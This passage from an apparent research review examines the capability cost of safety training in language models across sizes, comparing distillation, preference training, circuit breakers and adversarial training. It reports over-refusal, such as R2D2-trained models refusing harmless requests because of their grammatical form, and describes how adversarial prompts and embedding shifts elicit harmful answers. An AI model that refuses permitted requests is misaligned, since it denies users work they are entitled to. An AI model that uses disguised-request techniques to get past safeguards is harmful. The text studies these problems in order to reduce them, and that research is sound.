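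After this training, the larger Llama 2 model made fewer false refusals on XSTest than the smaller one, but the larger Llama 3.1 model still refused 14% and the smaller one 8%. The researchers' conclusion that larger models make fewer false refusals therefore holds only for Llama 2. An earlier test of the official Gemma chat models gives better evidence that larger models benefit more from reflection. Prompting the models to explain the request before answering raised the share of harmless requests answered from 52% to 68% at 7 billion parameters, but only from 48% to 54% at 2 billion.

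The explanations had no clear effect on general ability. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K rose or fell by at most three points, with no pattern by model size. But Si and colleagues compared versions of safety-tuned models with one another and gave no scores from before the tuning, so we can't tell from their results how the safety tuning itself affected general ability.

### Preference training

Comparisons across sizes are rarer for preference training than for supervised safety tuning. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) covers models from Llama-3.2-3B to Mistral-7B. Compared with training only on examples of safety reasoning, ordinary DPO made the models safer but lowered Mistral's general usefulness score from 48.3% to 41.5%. The paper's own variant of DPO made most of the models safer still and kept their usefulness competitive. Mistral's drop is hard to attribute to small size because it is the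 largest model in the range, but it also comes from a different family than Llama-3.2-3B, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

Rafailov and colleagues and Canale included smaller models in their experiments, but they were studying other questions. Their results don't show how much arithmetic or factual knowledge a one-billion-parameter model loses when preference training teaches it to refuse harmful requests.

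### Quality beyond right answers

A model can become less useful to talk to even if its test scores stay the same. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tested this by comparing the answers of safety-trained models with those of "unaligned" versions. They made the unaligned versions by editing the models' weights to remove the direction that controls refusal, without further training. GPT-5-mini judged which version's answer to a harmless but suspicious-sounding request was more helpful. They measured safety cost as the unaligned version's win rate, so 50% means that the judge had no overall preference.

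The four main models have 27, 32, 70 and 72 billion parameters. Yoon and colleagues left out smaller models because they follow instructions less well outside English, which would confound the comparison between languages. On the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the penalty from safety training was on average 19 points higher in five other languages than in English, and on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 it was 11 points higher. On Llama 3.3 it hardly differed. On Qwen3-32B it was lower outside English, apparently because the model's safety training had less effect there.

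Refusals account for only part of the loss in answer quality, so counting them alone would understate it. On the two easiest of the three sets of requests, the models rarely refused, but the judge still often preferred the unaligned answer because it had more usable detail or covered more points.

The win rates are a less convincing measure of the total loss. In English, the judge preferred the safety-trained Gemma to its unaligned version by a wide margin. This is more likely because removing the refusal direction damaged the unaligned version than because safety training made Gemma more helpful. On general tests in English, the unaligned versions of all four models scored 0.6 to 2.5 points lower than the originals.

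One other experiment, by Yoon and colleagues, avoids this problem. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, a model at the top of the small range, on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One version also got 20,000 more ordinary instructions, and the other got 20,000 examples of English safety data. This is close to a comparison with a helpful-only model, which outsiders can seldom make. In English, the version without safety data won 57.9% of the time. In four other languages, it won an average of 41.6% of the time, so the judge preferred the safety-trained version there.

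The corresponding figure for Qwen3-32B in English was 57.4%, almost the same as for the smaller model. But the researchers produced the two models' unaligned versions in different ways and used partly different test requests, so the similar figures don't show that size makes no difference.

In the same experiment, both 8-billion-parameter versions often wrote broken Korean, with bad spacing and fragments of templates, while the released Qwen3-32B wrote it normally. Safety data can't have caused this, because one version was trained without any. A researcher who had tested only the safety-trained version might have blamed the broken Korean on its safety training. None of the groups that trained a range of sizes measured fluency before and after training, so whether the effect on fluency depends on model size is unknown.

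### The largest models

Only two groups have extended a series like this to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, and both used DeepSeek-R1. Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom fine-tuned it and the six smaller models in its family, which have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 50,000 examples. They report much better safety and no significant decline in mathematics, science or programming. But they mixed general reasoning examples with the safety examples to protect reasoning, and this extra training could have offset losses caused by the safety examples. Sun and colleagues also took steps to protect reasoning, and found only small changes in overall performance in both DeepSeek-R1 and models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

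DeepSeek-R1 was close to the best models available in early 2025, but it is far behind today's best models. No developer appears to have published a comparison of a current frontier model and one small enough to run on a phone after the same safety training.

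## Does copying a large teacher cost less than training directly?

The small models in the STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 experiments learned safety by imitating answers from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. This is a form of distillation, in which a small "student" model trains on the output of a larger "teacher". In direct training, the small model learns from its own answers and from judgments of those answers by people or automated systems. If distillation reduces ability less than direct training does, developers of phone models who have a good teacher could avoid much of the loss from safety training. If it reduces ability more, some of the losses in small models may come from training them on another model's text.

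### What the student copies

A student model can copy a teacher's answers, rankings or token probabilities. Each kind of copying has its own loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce.

Copying answers is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on text from the teacher:

loss = −log p(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the teacher's answer and p is the student's probability of writing that answer. Every token of the answer counts equally. Developers often use a guard model, a separate safety classifier, to remove unsafe answers before training the student.

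To copy rankings, the student trains on the teacher's choice between two answers, usually with DPO:

loss = −log σ(β[log(p(y₁)/p₀(y₁)) − log(p(y₂)/p₀(y₂))])

Here y₁ is the preferred answer, y₂ is the rejected one, and p₀ is the frozen copy of the student from before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how close training keeps the student to p₀. The formula is the same no matter who ranked the answers. The training is distillation if GPT-4 ranked them and direct training if people or a safety classifier did.

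In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer itself. At each token, the teacher takes the student's text so far and gives its own probabilities for what should come next. The loss is the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities T and the student's probabilities S, added up over the whole answer. It comes in two versions, each a sum over all possible next tokens:

forward KL = Σ T log(T/S)

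reverse KL = Σ S log(S/T)

Suppose the teacher would start a refusal 99% of the time and a harmful answer 1% of the time, while the student would start each half the time. The forward KL loss is 0.64 and the reverse KL loss is 1.61, so reverse KL penalizes the student more for doing what the teacher almost never does. *PolicyAlign* (2026) uses reverse KL for safety training for this reason. If instead the teacher is evenly split between two good refusals and the student uses one of them 99% of the time, the two losses swap. Reverse KL therefore penalizes a student less for learning only some of the teacher's good answers, which is probably acceptable for refusals but less so for general conversation.

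*EOPSA* (2026) describes a blend of the two versions and a loss that uses only the token the student wrote. *SafeSteer* (2026) applies reverse KL only to a small set of tokens typical of refusals, which should leave the rest of the model's vocabulary unchanged.

### The case for a teacher

Reinforcement learning typically gives a whole answer one score, so a student that writes a 500-token answer gets little indication of which tokens were good or bad. On-policy distillation gives the student a target for every token. A strong teacher's answers may also be better than any the student could write, and they can cover mathematics and programming as well as safety, so the student may gain general ability in the same training.

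Zephyr-7B, which Hugging Face released in October 2023, was an early success. Its developers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on conversations from ChatGPT, then used DPO on answers ranked by GPT-4. They used no new human labels, yet the model outscored the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. This shows that a small model can copy a teacher's helpfulness cheaply. But the developers trained Zephyr to be helpful and said they had not addressed safety, so their results don't show what copying a teacher's refusals would cost.

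The Qwen team compared the two approaches more directly in its 2025 report on Qwen3. Applied to the same 8-billion-parameter model, on-policy distillation gave better results in mathematics and programming than reinforcement learning and used about a tenth of the GPU hours. That figure excludes the GPU hours needed to train the teacher, and the comparison did not cover safety.

Teacher-written safety data can also improve a student's mathematics. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on several safety datasets. The 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score rose from 85.3 to 93.0 after training on SafeChain, which includes harmless requests and long reasoning from a DeepSeek model. The same model's score fell slightly after training on DirectRefusal, which has no real reasoning to copy. The smaller, weaker models benefited less from SafeChain, which raised the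 1.7-billion-parameter model's score by only 1 point and lowered the 0.6-billion-parameter model's by almost 4.

### Text the student would not have written

A student that imitates a teacher's text also picks up the teacher's way of writing, and this extra change may damage other abilities. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* tested this idea by having the student rewrite the teacher's text before training on it:

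1. Take an existing safety dataset in which each example has a prompt, some reasoning and an answer.
2. Ask the student to put the reasoning into its own words, then do the same for the answer.
3. Throw out any rewrite that runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the instructions instead of following them, and use the original text in its place.
4. Fine-tune the student on the result in the usual way.

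The researchers did this with three datasets on the reasoning model s1.1-7B. Each example in one of them, R1-ACT, contains an analysis of what the user wants, followed by an assessment of whether it is harmful. The table's reasoning scores are averages over GPQA Diamond, MATH-500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, and its safety scores are averages over three sets of harmful requests.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, rewritten |
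|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | – | 38.3% | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting recovered 30 points with DirectRefusal and 21 with R1-ACT but only 3 with STAR-1. The best version still scored 9 points below the original model.

The researchers repeated the experiment with DirectRefusal on a larger model, s1.1-32B. On the three tests that both models took, training on the original text lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by an average of 47 points and the 32-billion-parameter model's by 26. With the rewritten text, each lost about 9. If this held up, it would suggest that the smaller model's larger drop came from imitating unfamiliar text and had little to do with learning to refuse. But the researchers report only one result for each version, and rewriting the text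 also made the models less safe. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, safe answers fell from 98.8% to 91.2% in the smaller model and from 91.6% to 82.0% in the larger one.

Some of the drop in scores probably doesn't reflect lost ability. Training on the original R1-ACT lowered s1.1-7B's MMLU-Pro score to 4.3%, and training on the rewritten STAR-1 lowered it to 7.6%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the trained models must often have refused, run out of tokens or answered in a form the scorer couldn't read. The problem may have existed before the safety training, because s1.1-7B started at only 28.7%, while an ordinary Qwen model of the same size scored 57.4%.

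The training was also harsh. This model lost 17 points when trained on STAR-1, whereas none of the five models that Wang and colleagues trained on the same data lost more than 3.0 on average. The researchers also tried gentler training, using QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a model quantized to 4 bits, and a fifth of the learning rate. With rewritten DirectRefusal data, the model gave safe answers 98.7% of the time and scored 59.2 on reasoning, slightly above its score before training. It is unclear whether the rewriting or the gentler training produced this result. The version trained on the original text had exactly the same three safety scores as the untrained model, so that training run seems to have had no effect.

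To support their explanation, the researchers compared answers to mathematics problems before and after training. Accuracy was lower when the wording had drifted more. That doesn't show that drift caused the errors, because a model that has become bad at mathematics will also write different answers. In a better test, they used 600 training examples and varied the share that the student had rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten.

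A model can learn to refuse from very little data. Training on ten examples from STAR-1 raised a model's share of safe answers from 38% to 98%, and the researchers conclude that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. But after the same training, the model answered only 30% of XSTest's harmless requests, so it may have learned little more than to refuse anything that sounds alarming.

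### Safety data in the student's own words

If the student can already refuse harmful prompts, it may not need a teacher. In ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues added an instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the student that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. They collected the student's own reasoning and refusals, removed unsafe responses with Llama Guard, and trained the student on the rest without the instruction. For harmless prompts, they used the student's normal answers.

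They also worked out why this should disturb the student less. Let α be the share of the student's answers to a prompt that pass the safety filter. For any set of target probabilities r that includes only safe answers,

KL(r ‖ student) = −log α + KL(r ‖ student's own safe answers)

The first term is the distance the student must move to stop giving unsafe answers. The second is zero only if the target keeps the student's safe answers in their original proportions. Suppose a student gives a harmful answer 60% of the time, a short refusal 30% and a long refusal 10%. Removing the harmful answer leaves 75% short refusals and 25% long ones, at a distance of 0.92 from the original student. A teacher that gives 10% short refusals and 90% long ones is equally safe, but its distance is 1.87. Copying this teacher moves the student about twice as far as safety requires, because the student must also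 change its mix of short and long refusals.

ThinkSafe doesn't reach the minimum exactly on harmful prompts, because the added instruction can change how likely the student is to give each refusal. The formula doesn't include the teacher's size. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on safety data from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, its reasoning score fell by 22.6 points, although the two models were almost the same size.

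The next table shows the loss of capability on four reasoning tests, and the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully, averaged over three test sets. Both were calculated for this report from the scores that Lee and colleagues published.

| Qwen3 model | Harmful before | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63% | 5.1 / 60% | 3.3 / 48% | 1.0 / 37% |
| 1.7B | 47% | 3.9 / 50% | −0.2 / 31% | 0.5 / 23% |
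| 4B | 30% | 0.5 / 42% | −0.1 / 25% | −2.7 / 6% |
| 8B | 26% | −2.6 / 39% | −2.5 / 18% | −2.3 / 6% |

With SafeChain, the loss shrinks steadily as the models get larger, as the size view predicts. On MATH-500 alone, the two smallest models lost 9.3 and 3.1 points, and the two largest lost less than 1. ThinkSafe used prompts from the same dataset, yet the smallest model lost only 1.1 points on MATH-500 and the next smallest lost none. For these models, small size seems to have mattered mainly when they were trained to copy another model's answers.

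The scores overstate the gains at 8 billion parameters. Every safety-trained version of the 8B model scored 7 to 11 points higher on GPQA than the original, including the one trained on DirectRefusal. Training on immediate refusals can't have taught the model graduate-level science, so the original's measured score was probably too low. Without GPQA, the SafeChain losses are 6.3, 4.1, 0.3 and −1.0 points, which still follow the same trend with model size.

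The pattern doesn't appear in the other family that Lee and colleagues tested, the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Training on SafeChain lowered scores by 0.2 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 3.6 points at 8 billion, and raised them by 0.1 points at 7 billion. As in *Safety Tax*, the smallest model may have lost little because DeepSeek wrote SafeChain's text and the model had already been trained on similar text. But the 8-billion-parameter model, which lost the most, had also been distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

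Unfamiliar text isn't always harmful, either. STAR-1's examples had a perplexity of 7.35 under Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 1.55 for ThinkSafe's, but training on STAR-1 still didn't lower the model's reasoning average. STAR-1 is far smaller than SafeChain, so the amount of unfamiliar text may matter as much as how unfamiliar it is.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that training a student on fixed text is flawed even when the student wrote the text itself. When they compared a small model's token probabilities with and without a safety instruction, the largest differences were in the first ten tokens of the answer, especially on openings such as "Sure" and "Here". Supervised fine-tuning treats these tokens like any others, so it mostly trains the model on text that has little to do with the decision to refuse.

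Their alternative, OPSA, is on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a frozen copy of the student with a safety instruction in front of the prompt. The copy is a useful teacher only if the instruction works well. Depending on which instruction they tried, unsafe answers became safe on 9% to 78% of harmful prompts, and the most effective instruction also produced the safest student. Fu and colleagues report that OPSA balanced safety and reasoning better than SafeChain or ThinkSafe on five models, with the same source of prompts and all the weights updated. The largest improvements were 8.85 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5.49 for a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

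On-policy training can be slow because the student has to keep generating new answers. Training Qwen3-0.6B took Lee and colleagues about 3 hours with ThinkSafe, 21 with GRPO reinforcement learning and 37 with their version of on-policy self-distillation. Both slower methods raised the reasoning average from 44.9 to 45.7, while ThinkSafe lowered it to 44.0. Adding a KL penalty on harmless prompts brought ThinkSafe's average up to 45.5 in three and a half hours, with better safety than either slower method. So the Qwen team's tenfold saving from on-policy distillation doesn't hold in every setting.

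### When the safety doesn't transfer

A student model can keep its abilities after safety training because it learned very little about safety. After SafeChain training, Qwen3-8B scored higher on reasoning but also gave harmful answers to 39% of harmful requests, up from 26%. A developer who looked only at the reasoning scores would have recorded a negative safety tax, meaning that safety training appeared to improve the model's abilities.

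Distillation for other purposes can also weaken safety. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues at Huawei (2026) tested 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters. They found that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were consistently less safe overall than the models they started from. In the worst case, distillation raised Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's rate of unsafe responses under one kind of attack from 7.9% to 58.6%. Under the same attack, though, some other models hardly changed or became slightly safer.

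These results show that a student can learn a teacher's reasoning without its caution, and can lose some of its own caution too. They don't show that copying a teacher's safe answers makes a student less safe, because DeepSeek had distilled reasoning, not refusals. This can be a concern even when the training text isn't harmful. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies the problem in Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 distilled reasoning examples. A keyword search flagged only 146 of them, nearly all for mentioning ricin in chemistry or science questions.

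This makes the order of training important for a small model. A developer who distills reasoning into a safe model may have to repair its safety afterwards, and the repair itself reduces capability. Li, Zhen and colleagues recommend making safety an explicit objective at every stage instead.

### Two methods for small models

Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, developed a form of direct training called Self-MOA and tested it on four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on harmful questions and answers to remove its safety training. Then they repeatedly generated new harmful prompts aimed at the model's current weaknesses and had the model write several answers to each. One automated judge scored the answers for safety and another for helpfulness. They trained the model on pairs of its own answers, using a version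 of DPO that pushes less strongly towards the more helpful answer when that answer is less safe.

The four models' average scores on four general tests ranged from 0.7 points lower to 1.6 points higher than those of the models stripped of safety training. But all four scored lower on Lambada, by 0.8 to 5.1 points, and higher on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation. Preference training can also raise perplexity, and the Lambada losses may have the same cause.

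Saha and colleagues found that models trained with Self-MOA were 17% safer on their attack sets than models trained on about 70,000 human-labelled examples, and Self-MOA used as little as one-eleventh of the data. Human raters gave the human-labelled version a higher safety score on two of the four models, although Saha and colleagues say the ratings confirm Self-MOA's superiority on all of them. Each model's ratings covered only 30 prompts. Both methods are forms of direct training, so the study doesn't show whether copying a large teacher would have done less damage.

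The other method, EASE, relies on a teacher but limits how often the student uses what it has learned. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) first looked for the best teacher for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reasoning models worked better than ordinary ones, and smaller reasoning models worked better than larger ones, perhaps because the student could follow their reasoning more easily. But a 7-billion-parameter teacher was too weak and sometimes produced harmful answers itself, so they settled on a DeepSeek-distilled model with 14 billion parameters.

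The student first learns to reason about safety from this teacher's answers to 10,000 harmful prompts. The researchers then identify which kinds of disguised request fooled the original model. In a second round, the student trains on answers that include reasoning for requests of those kinds, direct answers to ordinary questions, and short refusals of plainly harmful requests. This should teach it to reason only when a request looks like a disguised attack.

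The table shows the loss in capability, averaged over MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K, and the share of WildJailbreak prompts that the model answered harmfully. "Always reasons" is the researchers' version of deliberative alignment, in which the model reasons about safety before every answer.

| Model | Refusals only | Always reasons | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1 / 23.3% | 0.9 / 11.7% | 0.3 / 6.9% |
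| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.1 / 18.5% | 0.8 / 11.2% | 0.3 / 5.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0 / 12.7% | 0.8 / 11.1% | 0.7 / 3.4% |

These losses are small for models of this size, and the smallest model lost no more than the related 3-billion-parameter model. MMLU and HellaSwag each have over 10,000 questions, so the larger losses from refusal training are probably real, at least for these training runs.

EASE saves most of the time that safety reasoning would otherwise add. On HellaSwag, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 29 tokens before safety training, 317 when it always reasoned, and 31 with EASE, 90% fewer than with constant reasoning. At 13 tokens a second, a realistic speed on a good phone, EASE cuts the wait from 24 seconds to just over 2. On GSM8K, the saving was only 15% to 33%, because math problems need long answers anyway.

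The comparison still doesn't isolate the benefit of copying a teacher's reasoning. The refusal-only version was also a form of distillation, because it used the teacher's final answers. EASE's second round included 1,750 extra ordinary tasks, which could explain why it kept more general ability. Shi and colleagues also didn't test borderline harmless requests, so some of the safety improvement could be over-refusal.

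### A fair test

None of these studies holds data, safety level and compute all fixed. Fu and colleagues come closest to matching data and training settings, but on-policy training takes more compute, and their models end up at different levels of safety. The rewriting experiment uses the same examples and settings for both versions, but both start from a teacher's text. Lee and colleagues report training hours, which differ by a factor of twelve.

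A fair test would start from one family of models, with about one, three and eight billion parameters, and one shared set of harmful, borderline and ordinary prompts. Each model would learn from these prompts in five ways:

- imitating a large teacher's answers
- imitating its own filtered answers
- DPO on a large teacher's rankings
- on-policy distillation from the same teacher
- reinforcement learning with an automated judge

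A fair comparison would give each method the same total compute, including what the teacher uses, and tune each method's learning rate separately. Researchers would save checkpoints throughout training and compare only those whose violation rates and false refusal rates match, as measured by a different safety judge from the one that filtered the data. They would also repeat each run with several seeds.

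Each method would need a control trained only on the ordinary prompts, so that gains in general ability don't hide losses from distillation. The difference between each model and its control would measure the ability lost to safety training. If that loss rose sharply below three billion parameters when the student imitated a teacher's answers, but not when it learned from its own, developers of small models could avoid much of it by training on the student's answers instead.

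## Robustness training that claims almost no cost

A model that refuses plain harmful requests may still answer disguised ones. Robustness training tries to prevent this. Some methods search for a change to the prompt, or to the model's internal state, that would produce a harmful answer, and train the model to refuse despite the change. Others alter the internal state so that a harmful answer becomes incoherent, however the user asked for it.

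Training image-recognition models to resist manipulation usually makes them less accurate. But in 2024 several groups reported making language models with seven or eight billion parameters much safer under attack, with almost no loss of ability. If they were right, small models may lose little ability even when their training is more demanding than ordinary refusal tuning.

### R2D2 and the refusals that MMLU missed

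Later work often measures itself against R2D2, a method from *HarmBench* (2024). R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 adversarial prompts and goes on rewriting them during training so that they still work against the current version of the model. The loss has three parts:

loss = −log(1 − p(harmful answer)) − log p(refusal) + fine-tuning loss

The first part rises as the harmful answer becomes more likely, and the second falls as a fixed refusal becomes more likely. The third is meant to preserve general ability through ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat, a set of instructional conversations.

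*HarmBench* applied R2D2 to the pretrained Mistral-7B. The resulting model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, against 6.5 for Mistral's own instruct model, and the paper concluded that adversarial training can preserve general performance. The two models had different fine-tuning, though, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of R2D2. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) reports a cleaner test, which applied R2D2 to Llama-2-7B-chat and compared it with the same model before training. MMLU fell from 46.4 to 44.1, and a one-turn version of MT-Bench fell from 6.3 to 5.7 out of 10.

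Neither test shows the main problem, over-refusal. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as R2D2's harmful training prompts. Zephyr-7B, which comes from the same pretrained Mistral model, answered all 40, while the R2D2 model answered 17. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", so it had apparently learned to refuse requests because of their grammatical form.

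MMLU scores didn't show this because researchers usually run the test without the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's answer. A model can refuse most requests in a chat and still do well on a test that doesn't use the chat format. Without the template, the R2D2 model scored 61.7 and Zephyr scored 60.3. With it, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions and Zephyr refused none. *MixAT* (2025) reports that R2D2 scored 56.1 on MMLU without the template and an undefended model scored 56.2. With the template, R2D2 scored 47.8 and the undefended model scored 55.6, a gap of almost 8 points.

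### How circuit breakers work

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained a model's internal representations instead of its answers. Their method needs a circuit breaker set of harmful material and a retain set of text that the model should handle as before. For each text, training compares the representation h₀ from a frozen copy of the original model with the representation h from the model being trained, at chosen layers.

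rerouting loss (harmful text) = max(0, cos(h₀, h))

retain loss (retain set) = ‖h₀ − h‖

The cosine is 1 if the two representations point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The rerouting loss therefore pushes the representation of harmful text away from its original direction until the two are perpendicular. Taking the maximum with zero means that turning it further doesn't lower the loss. The retain loss is the distance between the two representations, so any movement adds to it.

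Suppose a representation has only two numbers and starts at (3, 4). Moving it to (4, −3) makes it perpendicular to where it began, because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. This move reduces the rerouting loss from 1 to 0 if the text is harmful, but raises the retain loss from 0 to about 7.1 if the text comes from the retain set.

The balance between the two losses shifts over the T steps of training. At step t,

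total loss = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

where α is a constant. At the start, all the weight is on rerouting, and by the end the two losses count equally. The later layers of the trained model then receive a representation of harmful text that they can't use, and the answer turns into a refusal or nonsense. The developer doesn't have to anticipate how users will disguise their requests, because the training targets harmful content and not particular prompts.

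Zou and colleagues used LoRA, applied the rerouting loss at only two layers, and trained for 150 steps, which should limit the damage to other abilities. Training took 20 minutes on one graphics card. The finished model needs no extra memory or time when it runs, which would matter on a phone.

| Measure | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.1 → 58.9 | 65.6 → 65.0 |
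| GSM8K | 42.9 → 44.1 | 78.6 → 78.5 |
| HellaSwag | 84.8 → 82.6 | 78.6 → 76.8 |
| Average of six tests | 65.4 → 65.4 | 68.8 → 68.3 |
| MT-Bench | 7.60 → 7.53 | 8.05 → 8.00 |
| Harmful requests answered | 76.7% → 9.8% | 38.1% → 3.8% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.0% → 3.4% | 2.2% → 6.2% |

The row for harmful requests averages over direct requests and nine kinds of attack. R2D2, tested the same way, scored 6.00 on MT-Bench, averaged 61.2 on the six tests, and still answered 31.7% of harmful requests.

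Zou and colleagues describe the loss of capability as less than 1%, which is true of the averages, but both models lost about 2 points on HellaSwag. That test is large enough that the choice of questions is unlikely to explain either drop. Zou and colleagues also released Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that scored higher than the original on both MT-Bench and the six-test average. Cygnet combines circuit breakers with other methods, so its gains don't show what circuit breakers do on their own.

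The change in refusals is harder to call negligible. The last row comes from 500 harmless requests in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Llama refused 11 of them (2.2%) before training and 31 (6.2%) after, almost three times as many. A developer deciding whether to add circuit breakers to Llama would care more about that increase than about Zou and colleagues' comparison with R2D2, which refused 10.6%, and Claude 3 Opus, which refused 20.6%.

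### Training against shifted representations

Continuous adversarial training, which Xhonneux and colleagues proposed, is closer to R2D2 but needs much less computation. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The method searches for a small shift in the prompt's embeddings that would bring out a harmful answer, rather than searching for words that would. The shift need not correspond to any real words, so ten steps of ordinary gradient search are enough to find one. Training then teaches the model to refuse despite the shift. The researchers count about 166 million passes through the model for R2D2 and 234,000 for CAT, the main version of their method.

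CAT protects general ability by mixing in seven UltraChat examples for every harmful one. A second version, CAPO, leaves UltraChat out because its IPO loss already keeps the model close to its starting point.

This is the only one of these early studies to include models below seven billion parameters. The last column shows how many of the 40 harmless requests each model answered.

| Model and method | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless answered |
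|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 38.9 → 38.3 | 5.76 → 4.64 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 38.9 → 37.5 | 5.76 → 4.58 | 100% → 100% |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B, CAT | 69.4 → 67.3 | 8.14 → 7.39 | 97.5% → 65% |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B, CAPO | 69.4 → 67.2 | 8.14 → 7.53 | 97.5% → 90% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 43.2 → 43.0 | 6.27 → 6.04 | 97.5% → 95% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 54.3 → 50.7 | 6.74 → 5.81 | 100% → 100% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 60.3 → 56.7 | 7.28 → 5.51 | 100% → 99% |

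Xhonneux and colleagues say in their summary that both methods maintain utility, but MT-Bench scores fell in all seven cases, by up to 1.8 points. Zephyr's score ended up slightly below the R2D2 model's 5.74, although Zephyr still answered far more harmless requests.

The losses don't follow model size. After CAT, Gemma 2B lost 4% of its guessing-corrected MMLU score and Phi-3-mini lost 5%, while the three 7-billion-parameter models lost 1%, 10% and 12%. The models come from different developers, and the researchers adjusted the training settings for each, so a modest size effect could still exist.

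A control experiment suggests that the table understates the loss for Gemma. The same preference training as CAPO, but without the shifts, raised Gemma's score on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, by 9.4 points. With the shifts, the score fell 2.6 points below the original model's. The adversarial part of the training therefore lowered the score by 12 points, and a comparison with the original model misses most of that drop. Phi-3-mini did slightly better with the shifts than without them. Each result comes from a single training run.

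Latent adversarial training applies the same idea deeper inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues searched for shifts in the activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 that made a harmful answer more likely, then trained the model to refuse under those shifts. They reasoned that later layers represent a prompt's meaning more than its wording, so training there should protect against a wider range of disguised requests. To preserve ability, they either also trained on UltraChat examples or penalized changes in the model's predictions on UltraChat.

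On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, latent training lowered MMLU from 63.8 to 61.3 and MT-Bench from 8.4 to 8.3. Ordinary refusal training left MMLU unchanged. The 61.3 is an average of three runs, with a standard error of 0.9 points. With so few runs, a 95% interval extends almost 4 points in each direction, so the true loss could be zero or as much as 6 points. The data are consistent with both the minimal side effects the researchers describe and a substantial loss.

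On Llama-2-7B-chat, latent training beat R2D2 on at least two of the three general measures. With latent training, the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell only slightly, from 97.6% to 96.2%. GPT-4 wrote those requests to resemble the harmful ones in style, so they test for R2D2's kind of over-refusal better than MMLU does.

### Are the tests too close to the training data?

Training on harmless text to preserve a model's abilities probably works best for the abilities needed for that kind of text. R2D2, circuit breakers, CAT and latent training all used UltraChat, a set of conversations, and MT-Bench tests conversation. A stable MT-Bench score is therefore weaker evidence of preserved abilities overall than it seems. The MT-Bench losses after R2D2 and CAT are more worrying, since training on UltraChat should have helped most with conversation.

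The retain set for circuit breakers also included XSTest, the best-known test of over-refusal, so running XSTest on these models tests them on prompts from their training data. Zou and colleagues avoided this problem by counting refusals on WildChat instead.

*X-Boundary* (2025) later tested over-refusal on other data, comparing circuit breakers with a new method the paper proposes. The two methods made Llama-3-8B-Instruct equally resistant to one multi-turn attack, but the new method's average over-refusal rate was 20.05% lower, apparently meaning percentage points. The researchers had no incentive to find the best settings for circuit breakers, the competing method. Even so, a gap this size suggests that testing on WildChat's ordinary requests missed much of the over-refusal, because few of those requests come close to sounding dangerous.

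Two defences can also have nearly the same knowledge score but very different refusal rates. With Mistral-7B, *MixAT*, which combines shifted embeddings with rewritten prompts, scored 52.8 on MMLU, and a defence that used only rewritten prompts scored 52.9. On XSTest, *MixAT* answered 55% of harmless requests and the other defence answered 85%. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a diffusion language model with simpler defences that only add text to the prompt. Two of them caused refusals on fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions but raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 points.

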